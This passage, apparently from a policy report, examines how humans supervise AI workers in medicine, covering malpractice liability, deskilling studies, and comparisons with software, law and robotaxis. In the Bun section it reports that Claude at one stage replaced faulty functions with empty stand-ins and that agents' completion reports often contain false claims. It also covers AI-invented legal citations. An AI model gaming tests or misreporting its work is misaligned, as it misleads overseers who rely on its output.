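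| Proof of competence | Accredited training and a national examination | Whatever tests the maker and the clinic ran |
| Liability | The patient can sue the clinician, who normally has insurance | The patient has to sue a person or company behind it |
| Change | Gradual, with experience | An update can alter it overnight |
| Reach of one bad habit | That clinician's patients | Every patient the system handles |

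The difference in liability matters most to the supervising doctor. If a physician assistant misjudges a prescription renewal, he has breached his own duty to the patient, and the doctor answers only for her part. When an AI worker makes the same mistake, there is no assistant to hold liable, so the doctor or someone else has to take on that share of the liability.

Chart review also works differently for an AI worker. A doctor who reads twenty of a physician assistant's charts learns about the judgement of a colleague who will be much the same next month, but if she reads twenty of the AI worker's renewals, she learns about the present version and may have to start again after an update. But an AI worker that applies the same faulty rule to everyone leaves more examples for an audit to find than a clinician who makes one mistake.

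A cap on how many workers a doctor can supervise makes even less sense for software, since one AI worker could serve a whole state. To copy that rule, a regulator would have to limit the number of decisions or escalations per doctor.

### One bad renewal in court

The patient whose second drug strains his kidneys is a good test case. The clinic's limits did not cover that drug, so the AI worker renewed his blood-pressure tablets for 90 days, and he now has lasting kidney damage. The supervising doctor reads a random 10 percent of each month's renewals and did not see his. This section describes the general American approach, which varies by state.

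To prove negligence, the patient has to show that someone owed him a duty of care, fell short of what a reasonable professional would have done, and so caused his injury. His clearest claim is against whoever wrote the limits. If doctors know that the two drugs are dangerous together, leaving the second one out of the limits looks like an ordinary human mistake, and the use of AI hardly matters to the claim.

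A claim about the audit is harder to win. Suppose the doctor skipped it for months. The patient must still prove that a proper audit would have prevented his injury, and reading his own renewal afterwards might have come too late. His best argument is that earlier patients had the same problem and that she would have found the gap through them. If n earlier renewals had this fault, the chance that a 10 percent sample would have included at least one is:

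1 − 0.9ⁿ

With one earlier case, the chance is 10 percent. It passes 50 percent, the usual threshold for "more likely than not", only at seven cases, and reaches 88 percent at twenty. Judges and juries rarely reason this mechanically, and the formula assumes that she would have recognised the fault when she saw it. Even so, under an audit system, however careless the person checking was, the first few patients injured by a new fault will struggle to blame her.

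If the doctor did the audit properly and her sample happened to contain no bad renewals, she has a good defence. The patient could argue that checking 10 percent was too little for this drug. The profession has no settled standard for how much of an AI worker's output a doctor should read, so the two sides' experts would disagree.

The standard may also shift against doctors who don't use AI. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) notes that AI could change what counts as reasonable care. In *Beyond Automation*, Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026) propose the term "professional exigibility" for the point at which a validated AI ability is established and accessible enough that people can reasonably expect professionals to consider it. If a renewal system reliably caught interactions that tired doctors miss, a clinic without one might eventually have to explain why.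 The same paper argues that oversight requires competence and independence from the machine, not just a human's presence. A court that accepted both points would expect the doctor to use the system and be capable of disagreeing with it.

**Employer liability.** An employer is normally liable for its employees' negligence at work. If a doctor is careless, her clinic is liable too. If only the AI worker made a mistake, this rule doesn't apply, because software is not an employee and cannot be negligent in law. Some scholars want to close this gap, including Mihailis Diamantis, whose *Employed Algorithms* (2023) argues for treating a corporation's algorithms similarly to its employees when deciding what the corporation is responsible for.

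Until courts or legislatures adopt such a rule, the patient can sue the clinic for its own failings. The clinic chose the system, decided how many renewals one doctor would oversee, and set the size of the audit. If it gave the doctor eighty automatic renewals a day to oversee on top of a full list of patients, it may be more at fault than she is. This kind of claim probably fits an A3 service best, since the important decisions at A3 are about how the service is set up, not about individual patients.

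Under product liability law, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The patient might argue that the design was unsafe because the system should have checked for kidney-damaging drugs regardless of the limits the clinic set, or that the maker failed to warn clinics about this gap. The maker would reply that the software worked as the clinic had configured it. But investigators of the Asiana crash partly blamed the complexity of Boeing's autothrottle, even though it had also worked as designed.

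If the limits did cover the second drug and the AI worker misread the chart, the claim against the maker is stronger, but a single error doesn't prove a defect. Every such system makes some mistakes, so the patient would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have made fewer.

American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. An EU directive expressly treats software as a product and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

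In the US, makers of drugs and devices can also argue that they need only warn the doctor, who then decides what is right for the patient. This defence is weak for a prescription renewal that no doctor saw, because a maker that sold its system on the promise that doctors needn't review each case can hardly claim it relied on their review.

### The moral crumple zone

In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how blame for an accident with an automated system can fall on the nearest human operator, who had little control over what the system did. This protects the technology and the company that made it. She called the operator's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

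One of her examples was Air France 447. The pilots made serious errors, but they had no control over the blocked speed probes or the misleading displays and stall warning. Early accounts could present the crash as the result of pilots forgetting how to fly.

The renewal doctor is in a similar position. Her name is on the prescription and she is responsible for the audit, so she is easy to identify and probably insured. But she didn't build the model, can't inspect its reasoning, and may not have chosen how many cases it handles.

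Contracts can deliberately assign responsibility to the supervising professional. Bettelheim describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The software's developer was not liable, because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. That outcome is defensible when a doctor looks at the result and decides what to do. If a clinic signed the same clause for an A3 service, the contract would assign final decisions to someone who doesn't actually make them.

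Mock-juror experiments suggest how ordinary people might judge doctors who work with AI. In 2021 Kevin Tobia and colleagues asked US adults to assess a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. People judged the doctor more favourably if he had followed an AI's advice to give standard care, but he got no similar benefit from rejecting its advice to give unusual care. In a 2025 experiment, Michael Bernstein and colleagues described a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Participants sided with the patient more often if an AI had flagged the abnormality than if the radiologist had worked without AI. They were more lenient towards the radiologist when they were told how often the AI raised false alarms.

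Both experiments used short written cases, with no lawyers or deliberation. In both, a doctor saw the AI's output, so they provide little evidence about a doctor who audits a sample. The results do suggest that a supervisor has a legal reason to agree with the machine, in addition to the habit of doing so. A clinic that wants doctors to override the AI when they disagree with it should record the AI's false-alarm rate, which may one day help to defend a doctor who did.

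Elish's idea describes a tendency and doesn't fit every case. An operator who has real control and misuses it deserves blame. If the renewal doctor wrote the faulty limits herself, she isn't taking the blame for someone else's mistake. Courts also don't always protect the company. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies which design, train and deploy AI systems are responsible for what those systems do. He added that "you can't just hold the end user responsible". His view is compatible with the Alabama case, because much depends on the contract and on what the doctor had the power to decide.

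### The AMA's plan and its opponents

The AMA has made a similar argument without using Elish's term. It says physicians shouldn't have to stand between AI and patient harm when so much of the technology's development and use is outside their control. On 29 October 2026 it published a framework on liability for clinical AI, separate from its framework for AI agents earlier that month. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the liability framework gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that it also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, which determine who covers whose losses.

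In November the AMA turned this into requests for legislation. Bettelheim lists them:

- Physicians who use an AI product as intended should have protection from liability if it injures a patient.
- AI companies should have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance data.
- Hospitals, insurers and vendors that require the use of a particular AI product should be responsible for harmful errors that result.

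Nashville Medical News reported that an earlier AMA policy already placed all applicable liability on whoever mandates an AI system. It also required developers of autonomous clinical AI to accept liability for its failures and misdiagnoses, because they are in the best position to manage those risks.

That reason is the AMA's strongest argument. In its example, an AI makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician may be unable to verify the inputs. Holding the developer or the hospital liable gives them a reason to connect the missing records, whereas making the physician pay would not fix the inputs.

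The plan has a weak point, however, because the AMA also wants physicians in charge, and it is hard to claim both authority over a system and immunity from its mistakes. The Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* describes an AMA policy that AI tools, including those for prescriptions, must work "at the direction of the treating physician". The AMA could answer that the protection covers only faults in the product, and that a physician who directs it carelessly would still be liable. That answer would hold only if the law defined "as intended" carefully. If the maker's instructions require the doctor to check every output, she loses the protection whenever she misses something, and she is again blamed for the system's mistakes.

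Jesse Ehrenfeld, speaking for the AMA, told Law360 that the Federation of State Medical Boards' principles would make the physician solely liable for harm from these tools, whereas the AMA favours shared liability. He said federal authority already makes the clinician alone liable if an algorithm discriminates against a patient. He seems to have meant a rule that, according to an AMA document, requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discrimination by algorithms, so not every biased output violates it.

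The boards' position has some merit. A patient knows who her doctor is and may never have heard of the company behind the software. Holding one person responsible is also simpler than dealing with three organisations that each blame the others. But making the doctor answer for everything works only if the doctor can refuse to use the system, and many employed doctors can't.

Hospitals agree with the AMA that developers should do more, though they would presumably resist its proposal that hospitals pay for errors by systems they require doctors to use. In its guide *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff expects vendors to resist promising broad indemnity to the clinics that buy their systems. Their objection is fair where the clinic controls the limits, the staffing and the records that the AI can see. A vendor that had to insure every clinic's choices would raise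 its prices or refuse to sell to small clinics, which are often the most short of doctors.

Under the AMA's plan, the man with the damaged kidneys could claim against the developer if the software misread his chart, against the clinic if it imposed the system and set bad limits, and against the doctor if she neglected her audit. He would first have to find out which had happened. The evidence would be in the developer's and the clinic's logs, and he would probably need a lawsuit to see them.

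## Do supervisors keep the skills they need?

The EU AI Act will require hospitals to choose overseers who have the necessary competence. A doctor may be competent when an AI worker starts but much less so five years later, because the AI worker has taken over the tasks that kept her in practice.

Three things can go wrong. *AI In Dental Education*, a commentary, describes them using terms from an article in *Nature Medicine*. Deskilling is when an experienced clinician loses a skill. Never-skilling is when a trainee doesn't acquire it because the AI does too much of the reasoning during training. Mis-skilling is when someone learns bad reasoning by accepting the AI's mistakes.

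All three problems are more serious for a supervisor than for a doctor who only takes advice. At A1 a doctor still decides every case, so she gets some practice and can carry on much as before if the software fails. At A3 the renewal doctor decides only the escalated cases, until the system breaks down and she has to decide all of them. If she is deskilled, she will be slow and unsure when that happens. If she trained after the system arrived and never learned to judge a renewal, she has no old skill to recover, yet the clinic relies on her to set the operating limits. And if she has learned from the AI that a two-year-old kidney test is good enough, she will pass the same mistake in every audit, much like an AI reviewer that shares the AI worker's blind spots.

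*AI as Teammate* (2026) describes deskilling as the most visible of these problems and, in principle, the easiest to treat. Earlier assessments show what the clinician could once do, and the hospital can restore the practice she lost.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma.

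In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The software then switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with 648 that the same 19 doctors did without it in the three months after. All the doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5.

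The study had no control group, and other things changed during it. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the study. The centres then took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the later patients may have differed in other ways. Rates also fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest, so those centres may have had a lucky three months beforehand. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of the dispute, adds that detection of advanced adenomas did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

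In the study's later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a lower share than they had found without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing doctors using it with doctors working without it whose skills it had already weakened. But the same figures could appear if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

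### Attempts to find the effect again

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

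| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse afterwards than at the start. But the experienced doctors' results are compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a small rise. The inexperienced doctors were learning throughout, which could hide a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

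Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors worked without AI on some days and with it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI, which would point to a lapse of attention more than a loss of skill. But a supervisor whose system fails without warning has to take over immediately and doesn't have weeks to recover.

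Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, also found no decline. They analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a Japanese centre that had AI in half its rooms. When working without AI, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving, and the others stayed about the same. A letter about the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that the doctors found large adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often in the rooms without AI, perhaps because the software drew their attention to trivial growths. The study did not assign patients at random, so this needs testing, but it is a reason not to assume that the AI performs better.

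*Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI only in the Polish study. All of these doctors used AI as an adviser and still did every examination by hand. A supervisor at A3 gets far less practice, so the studies may understate her risk of deskilling.

### Trainees

The clearest experiments on learning come from outside medicine. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems. Some could ask GPT-5 for help with the first 12, and could get a solution by typing "answer?". When they had to do the last three without AI, they did worse and gave up more readily than people who had worked alone throughout. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a similar result among high-school students learning mathematics. Unrestricted AI improved their practice scores but lowered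 their scores when they later worked without it, while an AI tutor designed to support learning largely avoided this harm.

Small medical studies are more favourable. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors and reports that those who had trained with AI later performed better than those who had trained without it. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, a review, describes an experiment with 12 trainees learning to read breast ultrasound. Those who learned with AI scored 52 on average, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied by themselves.

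These results don't necessarily conflict. People solving the fraction problems could use the AI's answers without working them out, while a trainee with a colonoscope still has to steer it and examine what the software marks. An A3 renewal service is more like the fractions experiment, because a trainee there could go months without deciding an ordinary case.

### "I approve too quickly"

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) is a year-long study of 42 cancer specialists and administrators at a North American hospital system that had begun to use AI to plan radiation treatment. The AI drafted plans and the staff reviewed and adjusted them, which is roughly A2. Planning became 15 percent faster and the plans slightly better.

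After some months, a senior specialist said, "I approve too quickly," and that his intuition was rusting. A planner who used to draft three or four plans by hand now often stopped after one or two, because the AI's plans looked good enough. By the ninth month, at least three planners said they had become slower at planning by hand. When the researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan without AI, they took longer than they used to.

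That exercise was informal, and most of the evidence is self-reported. Plan quality stayed within acceptable limits, so the study doesn't show that any patient was harmed. When one physicist argued for time to practise by hand, an administrator replied, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster." The usual figures were all improving, which shows why a hospital might miss the problem.

Some staff made their own arrangements to keep their skills. One made one plan a week without the AI. Another had colleagues predict the AI's plan before they ran it, and whoever came closest got a free coffee. A third reviewed a case with the AI off after three instant approvals in a row.

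### What the remedies would cost patients

Ong and colleagues propose that clinicians do a minimum amount of work without AI, just as pilots fly by hand when the weather is good and the workload is low. But if the AI is better than the doctor, her patients get worse care when she practises without it. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. At that rate, a doctor who did 50 colonoscopies a year without AI would miss adenomas in about four patients whose adenomas she would have found with it.

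The harm from those misses is uncertain. HMP Global Learning Network reports conference data in which 0.11 percent of patients developed bowel cancer between 6 and 36 months after a colonoscopy in the AI era, compared with 0.21 percent before it. If AI accounted for the whole difference, those 50 unaided examinations a year would lead to one extra cancer every 20 years. Some experts may do no worse without AI. It didn't help the experienced Norwegian doctors, and AGA's *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds* reports the same from specialist centres treating people with a high inherited risk of cancer.

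Nobody knows how much practice is enough. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their later colonoscopies without AI, so if their decline was real, that much practice didn't prevent it. For paperwork, practice can have almost no downside. The renewal doctor could decide ten requests a day with the AI worker's answers hidden and then compare. The patients would still get the AI worker's decision, and she would find out where she disagrees with it.

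**Measuring clinicians without AI** would show whether they need more practice. Their results with AI are a poor guide. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which people's scores with AI overstated how well they did afterwards without it. Ong and colleagues note that Britain's diabetic eye screening programme regularly tests the people who grade its images, but that most doctors face no such test after they qualify. *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, a European position statement by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, draws on expert opinion to recommend tracking performance before, during and after a hospital adopts AI.

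Testing clinicians on stored images with known answers takes some of their time away from patients but doesn't otherwise affect patients. Measuring skill in live procedures is harder. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one, a hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies before the change and as many after it. It could measure a department this way, but would struggle to measure a single doctor.

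**Simulated AI failures**, which Ong and colleagues also recommend, put no patient at risk either. The case for them comes mainly from aviation, where simulator training has its own weaknesses. Mori and colleagues found no study, in endoscopy or elsewhere, that tested training in working with AI.

**Unannounced periods without AI** test whether staff are ready on an ordinary day, which a planned exercise can't do. Ong and colleagues suggest these "surprise breaks" for places where AI has become routine. If the renewal clinic switched its AI worker off one morning, the doctor would get eighty more requests, which would take her two hours and forty minutes at two minutes each. The clinic would learn whether it could cope, but some patients would wait longer, and a tired doctor might make mistakes that the AI worker wouldn't have made. For a drip or an insulin pump, the clinic should run the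 test in a simulator.

**Delaying AI until trainees are competent** may harm patients the most, because beginners gain the most from it. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in about 8 more patients per 100 with AI than before they had it. Ong and colleagues favour some delay, so that trainees first learn to reason for themselves. Pedersen and colleagues would instead give trainees priority for the software. Mori and colleagues think the evidence is too limited to recommend any timing. A hospital could reduce the harm by having a senior doctor watch trainees who work without AI, or by letting the software check the images only after the trainee has given an answer.

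### Which skills can safely lapse?

Some loss of skill may be acceptable if care improves. *Stakeholder Perspectives of Implementation Barriers of Artificial Intelligence in Eye Care* describes this loss as an inevitable part of becoming more efficient, and gives electronic records and clinical guidelines as earlier examples. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), an editorial, compares the concern to fears about calculators in schools, which proved unfounded because teachers protected the core skills and moved on to harder reasoning. It adds that the comparison may not hold, because AI is also taking over judgement and interpretation.

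Counting blood cells by hand is an example of a skill that medicine could lose with little harm. Technicians used to count them under a microscope. Machines now do most of the counting, and trained staff look at the samples that the machines flag as abnormal. Few doctors could do a count by hand, but this hardly matters because a sample can usually go to another machine.

Reading a heart trace is different, because a patient with chest pain may need treatment within minutes and the doctor at the bedside has to notice if the machine has misread the trace. HIFA's *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance* (2025), an extract from an article in *The Lancet*, mentions evidence that automated readings have eroded this skill too.

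The two cases suggest that a supervisor must keep the skills she needs to recognise when the machine is wrong, or to keep the patient safe until someone else can take over. They also suggest that she can lose other skills, as long as someone she can reach still has them.

By this test, the night doctor must be able to recognise internal bleeding and run a drip by hand, but she needn't be good at adjusting 22 drips every few minutes. The renewal doctor has to know which drugs are dangerous together and which patients need a new decision, but she can forget how to fill in the order form. A doctor who does colonoscopies should still be able to spot adenomas, so that she can catch the ones the software misses.

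In radiation planning, the department's skills matter more than any one person's. If the software failed for a week, patients partway through treatment couldn't safely wait for long, so the hospital would need enough people who could plan their treatment by hand. The others could let that skill fade, but they would still need to recognize a bad plan, and the specialist who approved too quickly was losing that ability.

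## How do other professions supervise AI workers?

A supervisor who has kept her skills still needs time to use them. How much time depends on how long it takes to check a piece of work compared with doing it:

r = time to check the work / time to do it

Suppose a supervisor checks every case an AI worker handles and redoes the share p that is wrong. If checking a case takes r times as long as doing it herself, she spends r + p of the time that doing all the work herself would take. Checking every case therefore saves her time only if r + p is less than 1. In the renewal clinic, a careful check takes about as long as a renewal from scratch, so r is about 1. For the doctors who reviewed g-AMIE's interviews, r was about 0.6.

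The ratio of AI workers to human supervisors can be much lower in software and law than at a company with thousands of driverless cars, which can't afford to have someone watch every journey.

### Software: a million automatic checks

Bun is a widely used program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors. He estimated that three engineers would have needed a year to translate its 535,496 lines by hand. In May 2026, Claude did the job in 11 days under his supervision, with about 64 copies running at the peak. The work cost about $165,000 at list prices. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) explains how he decided the result was good enough to adopt. He works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025.

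The translation added just over a million lines. Someone reading 400 lines an hour, which is fast for careful review, would need about 2,500 hours to read them all. Three engineers work roughly 6,000 hours a year, so r would be about 0.4. That would save time, but the reading would still take one person more than a year.

Sumner relied mainly on automated tests, each of which runs part of the program and compares the result with the right answer. Bun's developers had written the tests in a different language from either version of the program, so they worked on the new version unchanged. On one Linux system they made 1,386,826 comparisons. Sumner adopted the new code only after every test had passed on all six platforms. He also confirmed that the tests were really running, which was sensible because Claude had at one stage replaced faulty functions with empty stand-ins.

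At least two other copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to assume it was wrong. They caught serious errors that looked plausible, though reviewers that use the same model as the author may miss the same errors. Sumner read the translation guide, checked that the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies, and compared much of the new code with the old himself. When he found a recurring fault, he changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

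Tests cover only the situations that somebody thought of. Sumner counts 19 known faults that the translation introduced, all since fixed. One came from a line that looked the same in both languages. It checked a condition and also added a file to a list. Rust leaves such checks out of the finished product, so Bun stopped adding the file there, although the developers' own test version still worked. In another case, Claude left a temporary number in the code, which cut the filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, fewer than some real projects needed.

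The new version did work in practice. Anthropic built it into its coding tool in June, and in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, Willison (2026) found it in his own copy. But people seem to have struggled to keep up with the agents. In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, Lockwood (2026) counted 1,277 open proposals from the project's bot on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July, an increase of about 67 a day. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen later put all open proposals at more than 5,000, and complained that the general release promised for 7 July had not appeared by mid-August. Some of these proposals may be duplicates, but even when tests show that a change works, someone has to decide whether Bun needs it.

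Bun was a single project led by an expert on the old code, so it is little evidence of how well engineers in general review agents' work. It was also unusually easy to check, because the old program showed what the correct results were. An engineer who asks for a new feature has no old version to compare it with. The agent's report that it has finished is weak evidence that the feature works, since such reports often contain false claims.

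### Law: a cheap check that lawyers skip

Lawyers were responsible for drafts written by other people long before AI. The American Bar Association's model rules, which most states have adopted in some form, require supervising lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that junior lawyers and other staff meet professional standards. In federal court, a lawyer who signs a filing also certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it.

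The association's Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024, applied these duties to generative AI. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, quotes the opinion's requirement that managing lawyers "must establish clear policies" on the use of AI. Under the opinion, how much lawyers should check an AI's work depends on the tool and the task. Lawyers who bill by the hour may charge for the time they spend reviewing an AI's draft, but not for the hours it saved them.

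Suppose a brief takes 20 hours to write and cites 30 cases. Confirming that each case exists takes perhaps two minutes, or an hour in all, so r, the ratio of checking time to writing time, is 0.05. Reading enough of each case to see whether it supports the argument might take 15 minutes per case, which raises r to about 0.4. Finding an important case that the draft left out could take almost as long as the original research.

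Many lawyers have not even confirmed that their cases exist. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of court decisions about material that AI invented, mostly citations. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 in December 2025. By 10 October 2026 it was 2,184, according to Vaquill, with 1,492 in the United States. Most of the American cases involved people representing themselves, but 587 involved lawyers:

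| Year | US decisions involving lawyers |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to 10 October | 361 |

These counts can't be converted into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble. Wider use probably explains part of the rise. Among the American entries for lawyers that include a sum of money, the median is $3,000 and the highest is about $110,000. Several courts have said they would have been more lenient if the lawyer had been candid.

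Policies and training don't guarantee that anyone checks the AI's work. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer who chaired the AI subcommittee of a firm that had trained more than 200 employees. When he learned that quotations in his filing did not exist, he removed the quotation marks but left his inaccurate account of the cases, which he would have had to read the cases to correct. The court fined him $2,500.

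Specialised legal tools make mistakes too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found leading research products hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 percent. Those products have changed since, but in April 2026 a federal appeals court dealt with a lawyer who had used one of the best known. One state recently changed its court rules to require filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

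Like the doctor with a hundred drafted renewals, a lawyer can sign a brief he has had little chance to check. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found three lawyers had breached conduct rules over one brief. The judge fined two but not the third, who had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway.

Courts have one advantage over clinics because opposing lawyers have a reason to look for mistakes. In New York, a judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to those who had exposed his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Opposing lawyers don't always catch mistakes in time. For a Georgia case decided in May 2026, Charlotin lists both a prosecutor and a judge as having relied on invented cases. The state's supreme court had to throw out the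 trial court's order.

### Driverless vehicles: help on request

Watching one driverless car continuously would take a person as long as driving it, so r would be 1. Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, doesn't supervise its cars this way. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that remote staff answer questions from the cars, which can reject the advice. In February 2026, about 70 staff were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. By June the fleet had grown to nearly 4,000, according to Miller's *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (2026).

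Under the fan-out formula, such a ratio works only if the cars seldom need help. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that all seven companies it asked refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Waymo's own figures, however, imply that its staff can have spent an average of no more than about 1.8 minutes on each ride, since seventy people on duty around the clock provide about 706,000 minutes a week and the cars gave more than 400,000 rides a week.

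Remote staff can give a wrong answer. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

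The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether the agent had a US driving licence or received outdated information over a slow connection. A missing licence seems an unlikely cause, because Waymo's staff with only foreign licences work abroad. A slow connection also seems unlikely, because the car was standing still. The agent apparently made a mistake, and the car did not reject the advice, although Waymo says it can.

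Staff can also receive too many questions at once. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars treated dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes requested confirmation from staff first. Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that requests were far above normal from about 5 p.m., and that some cars waited at intersections for an answer. The company suspended its service 55 minutes later. Its cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that day, though not all because of the lights. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, and one delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, according to the city's transportation authority, SFCTA.

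Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. A staffing plan based on average demand depends on cars running into trouble independently, but here hundreds had the same problem at once. Waymo has since added an alert for surges in demand and a way to tell the cars that an area has lost power.

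Driving a car remotely brings other risks. Tesla lets its remote staff drive at up to 10 miles per hour. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes a car that hit a tree stump in May, the third crash Tesla has reported with a remote operator in control. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, rules out remote driving. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) explains that a truck should make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answers its request.

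Remote staff who wait for a car to request help can't help when it fails to detect its own mistake. The June recall followed reports of Waymo cars driving past closed ramps into construction sites. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that California ordered the company off its freeways in November after further incidents in construction zones. Wilson's *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (2026) reports that federal regulators are also asking why cars kept passing school buses after a software recall meant to prevent it.

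### What carries over to medicine

| Work | Cheap check beforehand | When a mistake usually shows | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a program | Automated tests | Within minutes if a test covers it, otherwise when users complain | Usually, by restoring the old version |
| Writing a legal brief | Looking up each citation | When the other side or the judge reads it | Sometimes, by correcting the filing |
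| Driving a car | Simulations and test drives | Often at once | Not after a crash |
| Renewing a prescription | Fixed rules on drug, dose and test dates | After weeks or months, or never | Only until the patient takes the tablets |

A clinic can learn most from Bun's tests, because they didn't depend on anyone remembering to check. Ordinary software could enforce the operating limits and also confirm that every result the AI worker cites is in the record, much as a lawyer looks up a citation. These checks would take none of the doctor's time.

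They would still miss a new drug that nobody had entered in the chart, just as looking up citations misses a case that the draft left out. Medicine also has few answers as clear as Bun's. Doctors in Utah's pilot disagreed over some renewals, so a test will not always have an agreed answer. A closer match to Bun would be moving patients' medication lists to a new record system, where software can compare each entry with the original.

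Sumner could also tolerate discovering some mistakes late. He adopted the new code in May but at first offered it to the public only as a preview, and users who hit a fault could return to the old version. A clinic can copy part of this by having the AI worker make decisions that nobody acts on, then comparing them with the doctor's. That would reveal disagreements without harming anyone, but it wouldn't show how patients would fare months later if the AI worker's decisions were followed.

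In medicine, pharmacists come closest to the opposing lawyer who looks for mistakes in a legal case. They have separate records and their own duty to the patient, and Utah's pilot already lets them ask for a doctor.

A likely medical equivalent of the San Francisco power cut is a laboratory computer failure, which could put every renewal that needed a recent blood test outside the operating limits at once. The doctor might then have to handle all hundred of the day's requests, though most could wait until the next day. On a ward where an AI worker controls the drips, the hospital would need enough staff on call to take over many of them within minutes.
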